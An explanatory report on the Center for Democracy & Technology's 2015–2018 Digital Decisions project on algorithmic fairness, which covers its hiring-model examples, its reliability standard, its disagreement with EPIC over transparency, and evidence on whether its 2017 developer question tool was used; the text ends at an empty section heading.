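# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology's Digital Decisions project and its early work on algorithmic fairness

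## What was the Digital Decisions project, and who ran it?

Digital Decisions was a Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) project on the fairness of decisions that algorithms make or help to make. CDT, a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., started the project in 2015, released an interactive tool for software developers in August 2017, and was still issuing its long explanatory text on the subject in September 2018. "Digital decisions" was CDT's own term for using algorithms, machine learning, big data and automation to make decisions that affect people, such as who gets a mortgage or where police patrol.

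Jerry Berman, Janlori Goldman, Deirdre Mulligan, Jonah Seiger and Danny Weitzner founded the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) in 1994, and its first fights were over online speech, encryption and wiretapping. By the time of its *2019 Annual Report* (2020), it had a staff of 30 in Washington and Brussels. Digital Decisions was one of this small team's many projects, and CDT apparently did not later rank it among its landmarks. The report's 25-year timeline includes the launch of CDT's podcast in 2015 but leaves out Digital Decisions.

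### The basic terms

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions that turns information into an answer. *Digital Decisions* (2018), the explanatory text on CDT's website, compares it to a recipe. A bank uses an algorithm if it adds points for income, subtracts points for missed payments and rejects everyone below a certain total, even if a clerk does this on paper.

In machine learning, programmers give software a large number of past cases, and it finds patterns in them and applies those patterns to new cases, so nobody writes the scoring rule by hand. The bank would supply the records of past borrowers, and the software would find which details went along with repayment. The software's input is big data. The White House report *Big Data* (Executive Office of the President, 2014) used the term for data too large, too varied or arriving too fast for older methods of analysis to handle.

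Disparate impact, a term from American civil rights law, means that a rule that looks neutral produces a much worse result for one protected group, such as a racial minority, whether or not anyone intended it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organizations, gave an example in its *EEOC Big Data Comments*, a letter to the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Vendors sell software that screens applicants for entry-level service jobs and favors short commutes, because people who live near their work tend to stay longer. The rule doesn't mention race, but applicants from disadvantaged areas, who are disproportionately people of color, may live farther from the jobs, and the software will then reject them more often.

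### Why the question arose in 2014

A debate about government spying brought the issue to the White House. In a January 2014 speech on reforming American signals intelligence, President Obama asked his counselor John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of big data in government and business. On February 27, during the review, a group of civil rights and media organizations released the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. The groups called for an end to high-tech profiling, fairness in automated decisions, constitutional limits on police use of data, more individual control over personal information, and protection from inaccurate records.

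The demand about automated decisions mattered most for CDT's later work. The groups wanted people to judge such systems by their effects, particularly on communities that have historically faced discrimination. They argued that a system that doesn't account for existing inequality can easily reinforce it, and that independent review might be necessary. To address inaccurate records, they called for disclosure of the underlying data and a right to correct it.

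CDT was not among the 14 signatories, which included the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Leadership Conference, and two other technology policy groups, Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute. The list alone does not show whether CDT declined or the organizers never asked. The signatories had framed the issue as one of civil rights before CDT had a project on it.

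CDT did take part in the White House review, approaching the subject from privacy. Podesta's staff met with CDT, which also filed written comments. At a conference in New York that March, CDT's president, Nuala O'Connor, led a discussion group on "The Digital Self & Technology in Daily Life", and Corrine Yu of the Leadership Conference led the group on the civil rights principles. Press coverage showed the same division. *White House says big data could be used to discriminate against Americans* (Sullivan, 2014), an Associated Press story from late April, quoted the Leadership Conference's president on discrimination, and O'Connor on transparency and the need to update a 1986 law about access to private communications.

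Sullivan reported that discrimination had come up unexpectedly in the review's meetings. Civil rights leaders told officials about employers who map where applicants live and rate them based on it, but they could not point to specific cases.

The final report came out on May 1. In the covering letter, Podesta and four colleagues wrote that big data analysis had the "potential to eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in fields such as housing, credit and employment, which they called a significant finding. The worry was that a company could use data to sort people in ways that existing laws did not cover or that regulators could not see.

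The White House had some evidence for this, though less than the warning might suggest. One example was E-Verify, the government database that employers use to check whether a new hire may legally work. A 2009 evaluation found that the system wrongly failed at first to confirm 0.3 percent of US citizens and 2.1 percent of non-citizens, although many of those workers were confirmed within days. Another was Street Bump, a Boston smartphone app that detects bumps in the road. Its developers realized before launch that repairs would shift toward richer neighborhoods, because poor and elderly residents were less likely to carry smartphones. They avoided this by giving the app to the city's road inspectors first. Neither example involved a lender or employer found to be using a biased algorithm.

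The Executive Office of the President recommended that the main civil rights and consumer protection agencies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, acquire the technical skill to detect this kind of discrimination and draw up a plan for investigating it. The Leadership Conference and two research groups held a conference in Washington in October 2014, and the White House issued a progress report in February 2015. Podesta singled out the risk of discrimination as a "novel finding" of the first review, according to the Leadership Conference's *In Interim Report, White House Emphasizes Civil Rights Implications of Big Data*. CDT described its own project two months after the progress report.

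### What CDT set out to do

CDT described the project in *Digital Decisions: Building Trust in Algorithms*, dated April 2015. The organization said it was convening industry representatives, researchers, government officials and civil rights advocates to develop principles for the fair use of machine learning and algorithmic decision-making.

The meetings were to take place inside CDT's Internet Privacy Working Group, which CDT called a "trusted space" for sharing information and developing ideas. Companies guard their scoring methods, and an engineer is more likely to talk frankly about a flawed model among colleagues and known critics than at a public hearing. But with closed meetings, outsiders cannot tell who argued for what, and the project description names no participating company.

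CDT gave several reasons for acting. Computer scientists had argued that using an algorithm does not guarantee an unbiased decision, even though mathematical systems look fair. Predictions may be less accurate for minority populations because there is less data about them. People who cannot learn which of their characteristics counted in a decision cannot tell whether they were evaluated fairly. But CDT also called automated processes such as fraud detection and search engines "crucial and invaluable", and it wanted rules that would encourage innovation as well as protect rights.

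CDT therefore wanted industry and advocates to write down "realistic and forward-thinking protections that advance civil rights", with criteria that companies could put into practice. The 2014 coalition had told companies and governments what it expected of them, whereas CDT wanted companies to help write the terms so that they might follow them. In its 2018 text, CDT presented its guidance as a way for private industry to put the civil rights groups' principles into action. This approach risks leaving out any protections that companies refuse to accept.

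### From 2015 to 2018

The main dates are these:

- April 2015: CDT publishes the project description.
- 2016: Lisa Hayes, CDT's vice president of programs and strategy, tells FedScoop, in *Experts: Government can provide resources to support AI development*, that CDT has been developing a tool to help companies audit themselves for algorithmic bias.
- August 2017: CDT releases the first public version of the tool. The Living Library, a website that collects news about innovation in governance, reposts the announcement, and its *machine learning* page dates the post to August 8.
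- 2018: the project is the lead feature in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *2017 Annual Report* (2018).
- September 27, 2018: CDT's printable version of the Digital Decisions text carries this date.

The project began before 2016–2017, the dates that sometimes appear beside its name and that cover its most visible period. The April 2015 description is evidence of the earlier start. CDT also begins its announcement of the tool, which the Living Library reproduced in *Digital Decisions Tool*, by saying that it had started the project two years earlier.

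The project's end is harder to date. In the September 2018 text, CDT says it "is working with stakeholders" on guidance, but the sentence repeats the 2015 description almost word for word. It is good evidence that CDT was still distributing the material, but weak evidence that anyone was still meeting.

CDT also did related work that it did not always label as Digital Decisions. It worked with a team from the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information to study how people feel about online personalization, meaning search results, prices and advertisements that vary with what a company knows about the user. Participants rated practices on a scale from −3 to 3, where a negative score meant disapproval. According to CDT's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), average scores for personalization by race ranged from −0.29 to −1.66 depending on the context. Participants therefore disapproved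 on average in every context, though the mildest score is close to indifference. The study measured people's opinions about fairness and did not test whether algorithms treat groups differently.

CDT also worked on a practical case that year. Facebook let advertisers target users by "ethnic affinity", its label for an inferred interest in an ethnic group's culture, and Universal Pictures used the feature to show different groups different trailers for the film *Straight Outta Compton*. Critics raised a more serious concern, that advertisers of housing, credit and jobs would use it to exclude people by race. CDT worked with Facebook and civil rights groups, and Facebook announced that it would bar ethnic-affinity targeting for those categories. It is unclear from CDT's account how much of this outcome was due to its own work and how much to pressure from journalists and other advocates.

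### The staff

Ali (Alethea) Lange was the central figure of the early project. CDT listed her as the only contact in its 2015 description, and she wrote a CDT paper on policy for automated decisions that drew lessons from three case studies in different industries. The Living Library excerpted the paper under the title *Digital decisions policy tools in automated decision making*. CDT's documents do not call her the project's director, but these two roles make it reasonable to say that she led the early work. Her biography at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's center for research on the internet, gives her title as senior policy analyst in CDT's Privacy & Data Project. She had earlier worked in the US Senate for several years and later joined Google's public policy team.

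Natasha Duarte joined CDT after the project began, so she had no part in setting it up. The Org, a commercial staff directory, lists her at CDT from September 2016 to November 2019, which is consistent with her finishing a joint law and journalism degree in 2016. The Family Online Safety Institute's biography of her lists fairness in algorithmic decision-making among her subjects at CDT, and Upturn's biography credits her with reports on algorithms in government surveillance, content moderation, health apps and schools. She probably worked on Digital Decisions, but none of these three sources mentions it. In December 2019 she moved to Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that had been technical adviser to the coalition behind the 2014 principles, according to its *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*.

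They worked under Hayes, who spoke for the project in 2016, and O'Connor, who became president and chief executive in 2014 and still held the post in 2018. O'Connor wrote in her opening letter to the 2017 annual report that when CDT began looking at digital decisions, "few were truly contemplating" how bias could get into technology by accident. That is generous to CDT, because fourteen organizations had signed a statement on the subject, and the White House had published a report on it, the year before the project began.

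### Who paid for CDT

Several of the companies with the most at stake in any rules for algorithms were also among CDT's largest donors. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000 in 2016 and at least $200,000 in 2017. Their 2017 donations came to at least $1 million, in a year when CDT spent about $5.1 million. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *2018 Annual Report* (2020) lists all five in the top donor bracket again, along with Verizon. Corporations supplied 35 percent of CDT's revenue in both 2016 and 2017, more than foundations did. That figure excludes CDT's annual dinner, which brought in another 16 or 17 percent.

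In its 2017 report, CDT named the foundations that funded its work on elections, security research and health apps, but no particular funder for Digital Decisions. The project may therefore have run on general funds, to which these companies contributed. Their donations matter because the project sought standards that companies would accept, and Facebook was both a donor and the company whose advertising practices CDT was trying to change. CDT published the donors' names and giving brackets itself, and none of this shows that a donor shaped the project's conclusions.

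## Why did CDT think automated decisions could be unfair, and what standards did it propose?

In its Digital Decisions library, a long explanatory text from September 2018, CDT argued that people build their own choices into an algorithm at every stage, so a system can treat a group badly even if nobody intends it to.

The Center for Democracy & Technology opened its argument with the case of Ben Bernanke. In 2014, a few months after he stepped down as chair of the Federal Reserve, a lender refused to refinance his house, although he could reportedly earn $250,000 for a single speech. He had just changed jobs, which automated mortgage systems treat as a sign of risk. Bernanke presumably found a banker willing to reconsider, but CDT was concerned about how people with less money and influence would fare.

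### A hiring model, step by step

CDT's main example is a company that wants software to sort job applications and recommend whom to hire. The company first has to define success. It might want a diverse workforce or to save money, and the software cannot make that choice. If the company wants to save money, a good hire becomes someone who stays a long time, because replacing people who leave is expensive.

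Length of employment is now the target variable, the measurable outcome the system is built to predict. An excellent worker who leaves after a year therefore counts as a bad hire.

The next step is feature selection, in which programmers choose which details about each applicant will count toward the score, such as how long the person stayed in their last job or how far they live from work. In CDT's example, records show that past employees who lived closer tended to stay longer, so the software marks down applicants who live far away and rejects a disproportionate number of people from rural areas.

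Address may correlate with how long applicants stay, and predictions based on it can be right on average, but a rural applicant who would have stayed for ten years still loses points for where she lives.

Evolv, an analytics company, left distance out of its hiring model because it feared a discriminatory effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described a similar decision in its report *Big Data* (2016), without naming the company. The concern in that case was race, as in the Leadership Conference's example of short commutes. The FTC's list of protected traits includes race, sex, age and disability, but not living in the countryside, so a rural applicant probably has no discrimination claim unless distance also correlates with one of those traits. CDT's ethical argument covers both cases, because it held that designers should avoid marginalizing communities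 even where they comply with the law.

### Skewed data and proxies

A sensible target does not help much if the training records are skewed. CDT warned that a company may reproduce its old prejudices if it trains its software only on the people it hired in the past.

CDT's example of unrepresentative data was Boston's Street Bump app, which collected reports through smartphones and so risked missing poorer neighborhoods. CDT wrote that the method "was unintentionally perpetuating unequal distribution of public services", but the city had prevented the problem before launch. Partly for that reason, the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, called the 2014 White House report's two cases of discrimination, Street Bump and E-Verify, "almost non-examples". Street Bump is still a good illustration of how bias can arise.

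Deleting race from the data often fails to remove racial bias because of proxies, data items that stand in for a protected trait because they correlate with it. CDT pointed to a tool for predicting whether people under arrest will offend again, which includes a question about whether a parent has been in prison. The United States imprisons African Americans at higher rates than whites, so African American arrestees are more likely to answer yes. If a yes raises the score, the tool could rate them as more dangerous on average without recording their race.

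CDT admitted that hard evidence of algorithmic discrimination was "somewhat difficult to come by". People often found it by luck. For example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney saw an advertisement for an arrest record when she searched for her name, but not when she searched for traditionally white-sounding names.

### Four kinds of harm

CDT divided harmful decisions into four overlapping kinds: unreliable, low-quality, disparate in their impact, and unaccountable.

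In this part of its account, CDT described an unreliable system as one that leads people to trust it more than they should. For example, the developer Bill Sourour confessed to building a drug company's health quiz for teenage girls that recommended the company's drug whatever they answered. CDT distinguished reliability from accuracy. An online personality quiz does not need to be accurate, as long as people can tell how little to trust it.

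Low-quality decisions come from poor data, bad logic or a task the system cannot do well, and they matter more when the stakes are higher. CDT's example was software that predicts violent crime, which is hard to predict because it is rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10 people in a population of 10,000 will commit a violent crime. A tool correctly flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, or about 500 people, so fewer than 2 percent of its warnings are right.

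Disparate impact can occur even when the statistics are sound and the goal seems reasonable. For example, a company may use software to find applicants who resemble its successful employees. If discrimination kept women and people of color out of those jobs, the software will probably favor white men.

CDT illustrated unaccountable decisions with a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Credit card companies infer an "e-credit score" for visitors to their websites from information such as browsing habits, and use it to decide whether to show them cards with high or low interest rates. The visitors do not know that the score exists, so they cannot dispute it.

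### Fairness, explanation and audits

CDT drew most of its standards from statements that other groups had published, including the 2014 civil rights principles. The common themes it listed were fairness, explainability, auditability and accuracy. It discussed the first three at length but did not discuss accuracy separately, and in its closing list it replaced accuracy with reliability without explaining why. Accuracy means that a system's output matches the world, whereas reliability, as CDT came to define it, means that the output matches what the designers expected.

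People who argue about fairness often mean different things by it. Privacy specialists think of the Fair Information Practice Principles, a framework that supports fair treatment in a process through ideas such as notice and choice. To a statistician, a die is fair if it is equally likely to land on each side. Companies often argue that they are fair if customers can make an informed choice.

CDT found none of these adequate and turned to civil rights law, parts of which judge a policy by its effects on communities. It reasoned that automated decisions put vulnerable people and statistical minorities at greater risk, so fairness has to mean more than treating individuals equally. The hiring model, for example, applies one formula to everyone, so an inspector who looked only at the procedure might miss the disadvantage to rural applicants, which shows up in a count of who passed.

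CDT acknowledged that fair outcomes are difficult to prove, because a reviewer needs some knowledge of the process and a representative sample of its results. It also did not specify how large a gap in outcomes has to be before it is unfair. The FTC's 2016 report is more exact about credit. If a lender's neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group, the lender has to show that the policy meets a legitimate business need, and may still be liable if a less discriminatory policy would have met that need. The library offers no comparable test to a designer who finds a gap.

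US law already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Machine learning makes this harder because developers cannot always say why their system produced a particular result. CDT therefore wanted companies to explain the rationale for a decision rather than the mechanics. Roughly, this meant saying which factors count and which of the person's own characteristics entered into the decision. CDT drew on the *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) from the US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. The statement calls for explanations of both an algorithm's procedures and its specific decisions.

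CDT's practical model was the credit-scoring company FICO. FICO tells the public in general terms which factors go into its score and how much each one counts, so borrowers can work out how to improve their scores and anyone can argue about whether those factors should count.

An explanation may help one applicant, but finding an unfair pattern across thousands requires an audit. Audits depend on records, but some systems keep learning as they run, so a company may be unable to reproduce a decision it made last month. CDT wanted companies to document the reasons for their main design choices and name who was responsible for changes, starting during development rather than after a complaint. In the hiring case, the company would record why it chose length of employment as the target and why it included distance as a factor. CDT also liked audits because they could provide explanations and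 redress without exposing trade secrets, and it thought they would be more credible if outsiders could review the results.

### The reliability standard

CDT suggested that advocates and policymakers ask for reliability when nobody can explain a system, audit it or otherwise prove that it is fair. Some people argued that such technology was too risky to use, but CDT thought that insisting on explainable technology would sacrifice too much of its usefulness.

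CDT's reliability standard requires that a system behave as its designers expect and that they be able to monitor and address deviations. The designers would first write down the outcomes they expect, identify which results they can and cannot explain, and then measure how far the system deviates over time. A result outside the expected range would prompt a closer look.

CDT took the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as its model. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and CDT described the agency's authority as "largely premised on ensuring that companies adhere to their own promises". If a company promises not to share customers' data and then shares it, the FTC can act. CDT conceded that this arrangement has "plenty of shortcomings", including that consumers may be exposed when a company fails to state clear expectations. But it credited the arrangement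 with making companies document practices they might otherwise have hidden.

The comparison covers only part of Section 5, because a practice can be unfair without breaking any promise. CDT relied on the FTC's power over unfair practices in its 2018 comments to the agency, *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century*.

The main weakness of the standard is that a system can meet it while producing unequal results, as long as its designers expected those results. Suppose that 100 urban and 100 rural applicants go through the hiring system, and 60 of the urban applicants and 30 of the rural ones pass, exactly as the designers expected. The system is reliable, yet rural applicants pass at half the urban rate. If the company later dropped distance from the model and 50 rural applicants passed, the monitoring would flag the improvement as a deviation from what the designers expected.

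CDT's text contains two replies. The first is that reliability was meant to work alongside fairness, which CDT wanted people to judge by results as well as process, so the fairness standard would catch the gap. That works here because anyone with the figures can compare 60 with 30, but it works less well for the systems that prompted the proposal, whose fairness nobody can establish. The second reply is that reliability was a stopgap that would create "at least some formal structures" while advocates, academics, policymakers and journalists developed clear standards of fairness. This is a reasonable defense of an interim measure, but CDT set no date or condition for replacing it.

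The paperwork might also help, because designers who had to write down the 60 and the 30 might notice the gap, or an auditor might find it later. But CDT's definition doesn't require them to divide their expectations by group. They could correctly record only that they expect 90 of 200 applicants to pass.

CDT called a drug company's quiz unreliable because it misled users: every answer led to the same drug. Yet the quiz did exactly what its designers intended, so it meets CDT's reliability standard. CDT was using "reliable" to mean both that users' trust is justified and that a system works as its designers expect. Requiring companies to publish their expectations would bring the two meanings closer together, since the drug company could hardly have announced how its quiz worked. CDT hoped the standard would inform the public, but its definition does not require publication.

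The FTC later asked whether businesses should certify that their data practices are reliable, judged against their own published policies. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which campaigns for fair lending, replied that federal agencies should set the standards, which would prevent companies from passing by setting weak policies for themselves.

### The dispute over transparency

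CDT called algorithmic transparency, meaning the publication of technical details such as a system's data and equations, "not a viable solution" to unfairness. It argued that companies have a strong financial incentive to resist publication because it could give profitable information to competitors. CDT also doubted that the public would gain much, because most people cannot interpret raw data or equations, and even an expert may be unable to detect bias in them without knowing the context.

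This was a change of emphasis from 2015, when CDT listed the lack of transparency among its reasons for starting the project. By 2018 it still wanted people to learn the reasons for decisions, but expected them to do so through plain-language explanations and audits. Others also shifted their emphasis. The Center for Data Innovation, another Washington think tank, held a panel in May 2018 on its proposal that policymakers reject algorithmic transparency in favor of "algorithmic accountability", according to ITIF's *Accountability in the Algorithmic Economy* (2018).

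The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research center, took the opposite view. In comments for the FTC's 2018 hearings, EPIC said that "secret algorithms are unfair and deceptive", conceal bias, and deprive consumers of opportunities. It urged the agency to prohibit unfair and deceptive algorithms, seek legal authority to require transparency, issue guidance on ethical design, and make one particular algorithm public.

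That algorithm produces the Universal Tennis Rating, a score for tennis players, many of them children under 13. EPIC (2018) argued that the rating affects young players' chances of scholarships, education and jobs. It preferred open systems such as Elo, the rating method best known from chess. A player who knows the Elo formula and the match results can recalculate her rating and prove a mistake, which she cannot do when the formula is secret.

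EPIC made a fuller argument to a Senate committee on August 21, 2018, mainly about government. EPIC (2018) wrote that people must know the basis of official decisions, "whether right or wrong", because democratic government depends on fair and open procedures. It wanted agencies to disclose the logic of algorithms that make decisions about individuals, and to explain decisions to the people affected on request. It also wanted Congress to stop agencies from withholding algorithms as trade secrets under the Freedom of Information Act. EPIC cited the same computing society statement as CDT.

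CDT's commercial objections do not rebut much of this. A public agency has no competitors, even if its supplier does. Companies' reluctance to disclose is a good reason to doubt that they will do so voluntarily, but EPIC was asking for laws that would require it.

CDT argues more convincingly when it questions the value of equations. A rural applicant who read the hiring formula would see that distance lowers her score, but she would need the results to learn that rural applicants pass at half the urban rate. Still, she would know from the formula what to challenge. A general explanation like FICO's would help her do that only if the company chose to mention distance.

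Some transparency proposals avoid CDT's objection because they do not depend on reading equations. In *How algorithmic decision tools impact consumer welfare*, comments for Upturn, Bogen, Rieke and Masuga urged the FTC to encourage advertising platforms to make all ads and their targeting criteria public. Researchers could then examine what a platform shows people, and on what basis, without needing its code.

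CDT and EPIC disagree most about systems that even their makers cannot explain. EPIC's *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce*, filed in 2020, discusses HireVue, a company whose software assessed job candidates largely by voice and appearance. According to EPIC, HireVue sometimes did not know the basis for an assessment. In 2019, EPIC had asked the FTC to find the use of such "secret, unproven algorithms" unfair and deceptive. CDT demanded higher quality from systems that decide who gets a job, but it would let companies use one they could not explain if they could show that it behaved as expected.

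## What did the interactive tool ask developers to do, and is there evidence that it worked?

In August 2017, CDT released the Digital Decisions tool, an interactive set of questions for people who design automated decision systems. CDT hoped that engineers who worked through the questions while building a product would notice unfair choices in time to change them. There appears to be no published evaluation of the tool, so it is unclear from public evidence whether it changed any product.

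### From principles to questions

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) doubted that principles alone would change products. In its Digital Decisions library, CDT wrote that its principles raised important considerations for developers but were "not obviously actionable". For example, an engineer can agree that hiring software should be fair but not know what to do differently.

CDT thought that principles could become practical steps only if they fit the way companies create technology and respond to business motives. They also had to make sense to designers who lacked an intuitive understanding of the stakes. CDT saw two obstacles. Unfair outcomes are hard to anticipate, even if they look obvious in hindsight, and it is hard to give specific advice to a company that keeps its methods secret.

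Questions are a fairly good way around companies' secrecy about their formulas. CDT could ask how a company had chosen its data without seeing the formula, and engineers could answer in private, but outsiders could not check the answers.

Researchers later made much the same argument. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Morley and colleagues called in 2019 for a move from the "what" to the "how" of AI ethics. It also cites a finding that 78 percent of technology workers wanted more guidance on ethical issues. CDT's tool was therefore early, and there was probably some demand for it.

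### What the questions covered

CDT's announcement, which The Living Library reposted, describes engineers and product managers as the "first line of defense" against unfair outcomes. The tool's questions covered which data to train an algorithm on, which features of the data to consider, and how to test the result, as well as a company's systems for assessing risk and ensuring fairness. Developers could address the questions while designing and deploying the algorithm.

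CDT wanted developers to think about the "subjective choices" in their work. Its library illustrates these with an algorithm for sorting cucumbers. A grocer who wants high sales will favor smooth, shiny cucumbers, while someone who wants to reduce food waste will discard only the inedible ones. Neither choice is a mathematical mistake, but a question can prompt the developer to say which goal they chose and why.

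Other fairness tests rely on a calculation. Kuehnert and colleagues mention the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation that a group's pass rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The hiring model passes 60 of 100 urban applicants but only 30 of 100 rural ones, so it would fail this test if the rule covered rural applicants.

CDT's descriptions of its tool mention no such calculation, and no score or pass mark. This makes it easier for developers to complete the tool with weak answers, but questions can also cover choices that a calculation misses. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that a system that meets one technical definition of fairness in testing may still be unfair in use.

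### The hiring model again

CDT's descriptions give the subjects of the questions rather than their wording. The hiring model shows what each subject could bring to light.

Suppose the company trains its software on the records of past employees. A team that had to explain where the records came from might notice that the company has rarely hired anyone from the countryside, so the records contain little evidence about how long rural employees stay. The team could then look for better data, or it could simply write that it used ten years of personnel files and do nothing further.

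A question about features might lead someone to ask what else distance from work could be a proxy for. Evolv evidently considered this when it left distance out of its model. But another team could correctly reply that people who live nearby tend to stay in their jobs longer. The question would make the conflict between prediction and fairness explicit, but the team could still choose prediction.

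Testing should reveal the gap between 60 and 30 if somebody compares the two groups. A team could instead report only that the model accurately predicts length of employment.

A company answering questions about checks and risk might find that nobody is responsible for reviewing rejected applications. It could assign a manager, but this would help little if the manager had no power to delay the launch.

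CDT's descriptions of the tool do not mention the target variable, although its library treats defining success as the first choice in designing a predictive system. The descriptions give only examples of the tool's questions, so the tool may have covered it. If it did not, a team building a hiring system could answer every question carefully without asking whether staying a long time makes someone a good hire.

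This would be a common omission. Kuehnert and colleagues found that most responsible AI tools, which address problems such as bias and safety, are made for designers and developers handling data or building models. Few cover problem formulation, when a company turns a business need into a technical task.

CDT aimed its tool at unintended bias, so the tool depended on users who wanted to find problems. The drug company whose health quiz recommended the same product to every girl would have learned nothing from the tool's questions, because it already knew what its software did. The questions might still have given an uneasy programmer a reason to object.

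### Who used it?

CDT's own account contains little evidence that developers used the tool. CDT described it in its 2017 annual report, under the heading "Empowering Engineers to Make Ethical Algorithms", but did not say how many people had used it or name any company that had adopted it. In the report's opening letter, O'Connor wrote that CDT was working with companies and government agencies to raise ethical questions during development. Some of them probably saw the tool, but she did not say that any used it.

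*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for checking AI systems, lists CDT's Digital Decisions page among its references, and Kuehnert and colleagues cite the tool itself. These citations are evidence that people who study AI governance knew of CDT's work, but not that developers used it.

The tool also turns up in a study of how such toolkits affect the people who use them. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, started with 63 toolkits, including CDT's under the name "Building an Algorithm Tool". They narrowed the field in four steps:

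- They kept toolkits for technical practitioners, such as developers and data scientists, which left 38. CDT's was still included.
- They removed toolkits "from regulatory institutes focusing on regulations", which left 21. CDT's dropped out here.
- They removed those without evidence of recent use, which left 6. The evidence they looked for included search rankings, mentions in practitioners' resource lists and signs of community use.
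- They chose two with comparable designs for their workshops, one from Nokia and one from MIT.

Sadek and colleagues had therefore excluded CDT's tool before they considered recent use, so its exclusion does not show that developers had abandoned it. The reason for the exclusion is also puzzling, because CDT is an advocacy group, not a regulator, and its questions were about product design. The researchers excluded Fairlearn and Lime, two software packages for developers, at the same step and do not explain why.

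### What happened when people tried similar tools

The Nokia toolkit is a reasonable stand-in for CDT's because it is also an interactive website that prompts developers to think about their choices. Users go through a series of cards and type answers, which they can save. One card is about checking a system's performance in different groups, which would expose the gap between urban and rural applicants. The MIT toolkit, AI Blindspots, has fewer cards but adds examples, case studies and recommendations.

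Sadek and colleagues recruited 17 early-career AI researchers, all but one of them students, for four online workshops in spring 2023. Each participant imagined working on a chatbot that helps people manage their health and listed steps for making it responsible. Everyone used both toolkits; 8 started with Nokia's and 9 with MIT's.

The participants produced 153 ideas with the Nokia toolkit and 77 with the MIT one. They produced more with Nokia's whichever toolkit they used first. Four participants said the Nokia toolkit gave them ideas they would otherwise have missed, which is the effect CDT wanted from its questions.

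The comparison has several weaknesses, however. The workshops used 20 Nokia cards and only 7 MIT cards, and the Nokia toolkit produced fewer ideas per card, about 8 compared with 11 for the MIT toolkit. No group worked without a toolkit, so it is unclear how many ideas people would have had anyway. Two of the four researchers worked at Nokia Bell Labs, although they removed the creators' names from the copy of the Nokia toolkit that participants used. Listing ideas in a workshop also doesn't show that developers would change a product close to its deadline.

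CDT can learn more from the complaints. One participant said the toolkit kept asking whether they had considered something, and their answer was "no, and I didn't have time to". Another said the cards had only highlighted how little they knew about the law. Others found it hard to apply general questions to a particular product, or worried that the site would praise them no matter what they typed.

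CDT had wanted to reach designers who did not already understand the stakes, but a question alone may help those designers least. CDT's library, with its examples of hiring software and proxies, could have partly made up for this if developers read it alongside the tool. In the workshops, all participants appreciated the MIT toolkit's examples and suggestions, but some found its recommendations too vague, and one thought a case study could limit a person's thinking to the problem it described.

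Wong and colleagues had already identified a related problem in a review of 27 AI ethics toolkits, which Sadek and colleagues summarize. Many of the toolkits focused on technical work and made it hard for people without technical training to take part. They also recommended involving the people a system affects, but gave little guidance on how to find or approach them. CDT's announcement has a similar emphasis, since it addresses engineers and product managers, though a rural applicant might have noticed the problem with distance sooner than either.

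### Do toolkits change practice?

Kuehnert and colleagues examined 226 tools for responsible AI and found that only 36.3 percent, or about 82, came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. Even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. The researchers warned that people may misuse untested tools and gain a false sense of assurance. For example, a hiring team might treat a completed set of questions as proof that its model is fair.

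Even a favorable test may reveal little about how well a tool works for ordinary developers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who volunteer to evaluate these tools are more likely to care about the subject already, and that earlier studies did not control for this. Its authors suspect that the tools work better for such people. The participants in the Nokia and MIT workshops were volunteers too. If companies were free to ignore CDT's tool, the teams most likely to open it were probably those that already worried about bias.

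The best recent overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 161 studies of people working in the industry. It found that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines, and that practitioners are more aware of the issues than they used to be. But many practitioners still lack training and support from their employers, and the tools often do not fit their products or daily work.

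These studies provide better evidence of what people say about their work than of a tool's effects. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies, while only two studies ran controlled experiments. A direct test of CDT's approach would give its questions to some development teams and not to others, then compare the features the teams chose and the pass rates of their models.

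Nobody seems to have done this for a tool released in 2017, which is not surprising. Deng and colleagues began their search with papers from 2018, when they think most technology companies started to engage actively with responsible AI, and the earliest studies they found date from 2019. They now want researchers to test tools as part of a company's whole way of working. For the hiring model, this would mean finding out whether an engineer who discovered the gap between 60 and 30 had the time and her manager's permission to fix it.

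## What did CDT ask of regulators, and what carried over into its later AI work?

CDT made its most specific request to a regulator in August 2018, when it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against advertising that excludes minority groups or exploits vulnerable people. CDT reused some of the Digital Decisions project's text and sources in 2019 and 2020. The project's link to CDT's AI Governance Lab, which opened in 2023, is weaker because the Lab's founding director, Miranda Bogen, had worked on the same problems at other organizations.

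### Early advice

CDT's first policy papers on the subject were general. In her paper on automated decisions, Lange argued that how algorithms affect people depends not only on technical and legal limits but also on policy choices by companies and government agencies.

In July 2016, the White House science office asked the public for advice on nine topics in artificial intelligence. CDT addressed three of them in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which is mostly about jobs and proposes paid mid-career internships, lifelong training and help for people between jobs. On bias, CDT warned that automating a decision does not remove the prejudice in past decisions, and it called for better diagnostic tools, good data and diverse development teams. It wanted the government to work with companies and be "vigilant about preventing disparities and harm", but it did not name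 a law that an agency should enforce.

### The evidence CDT gave the FTC

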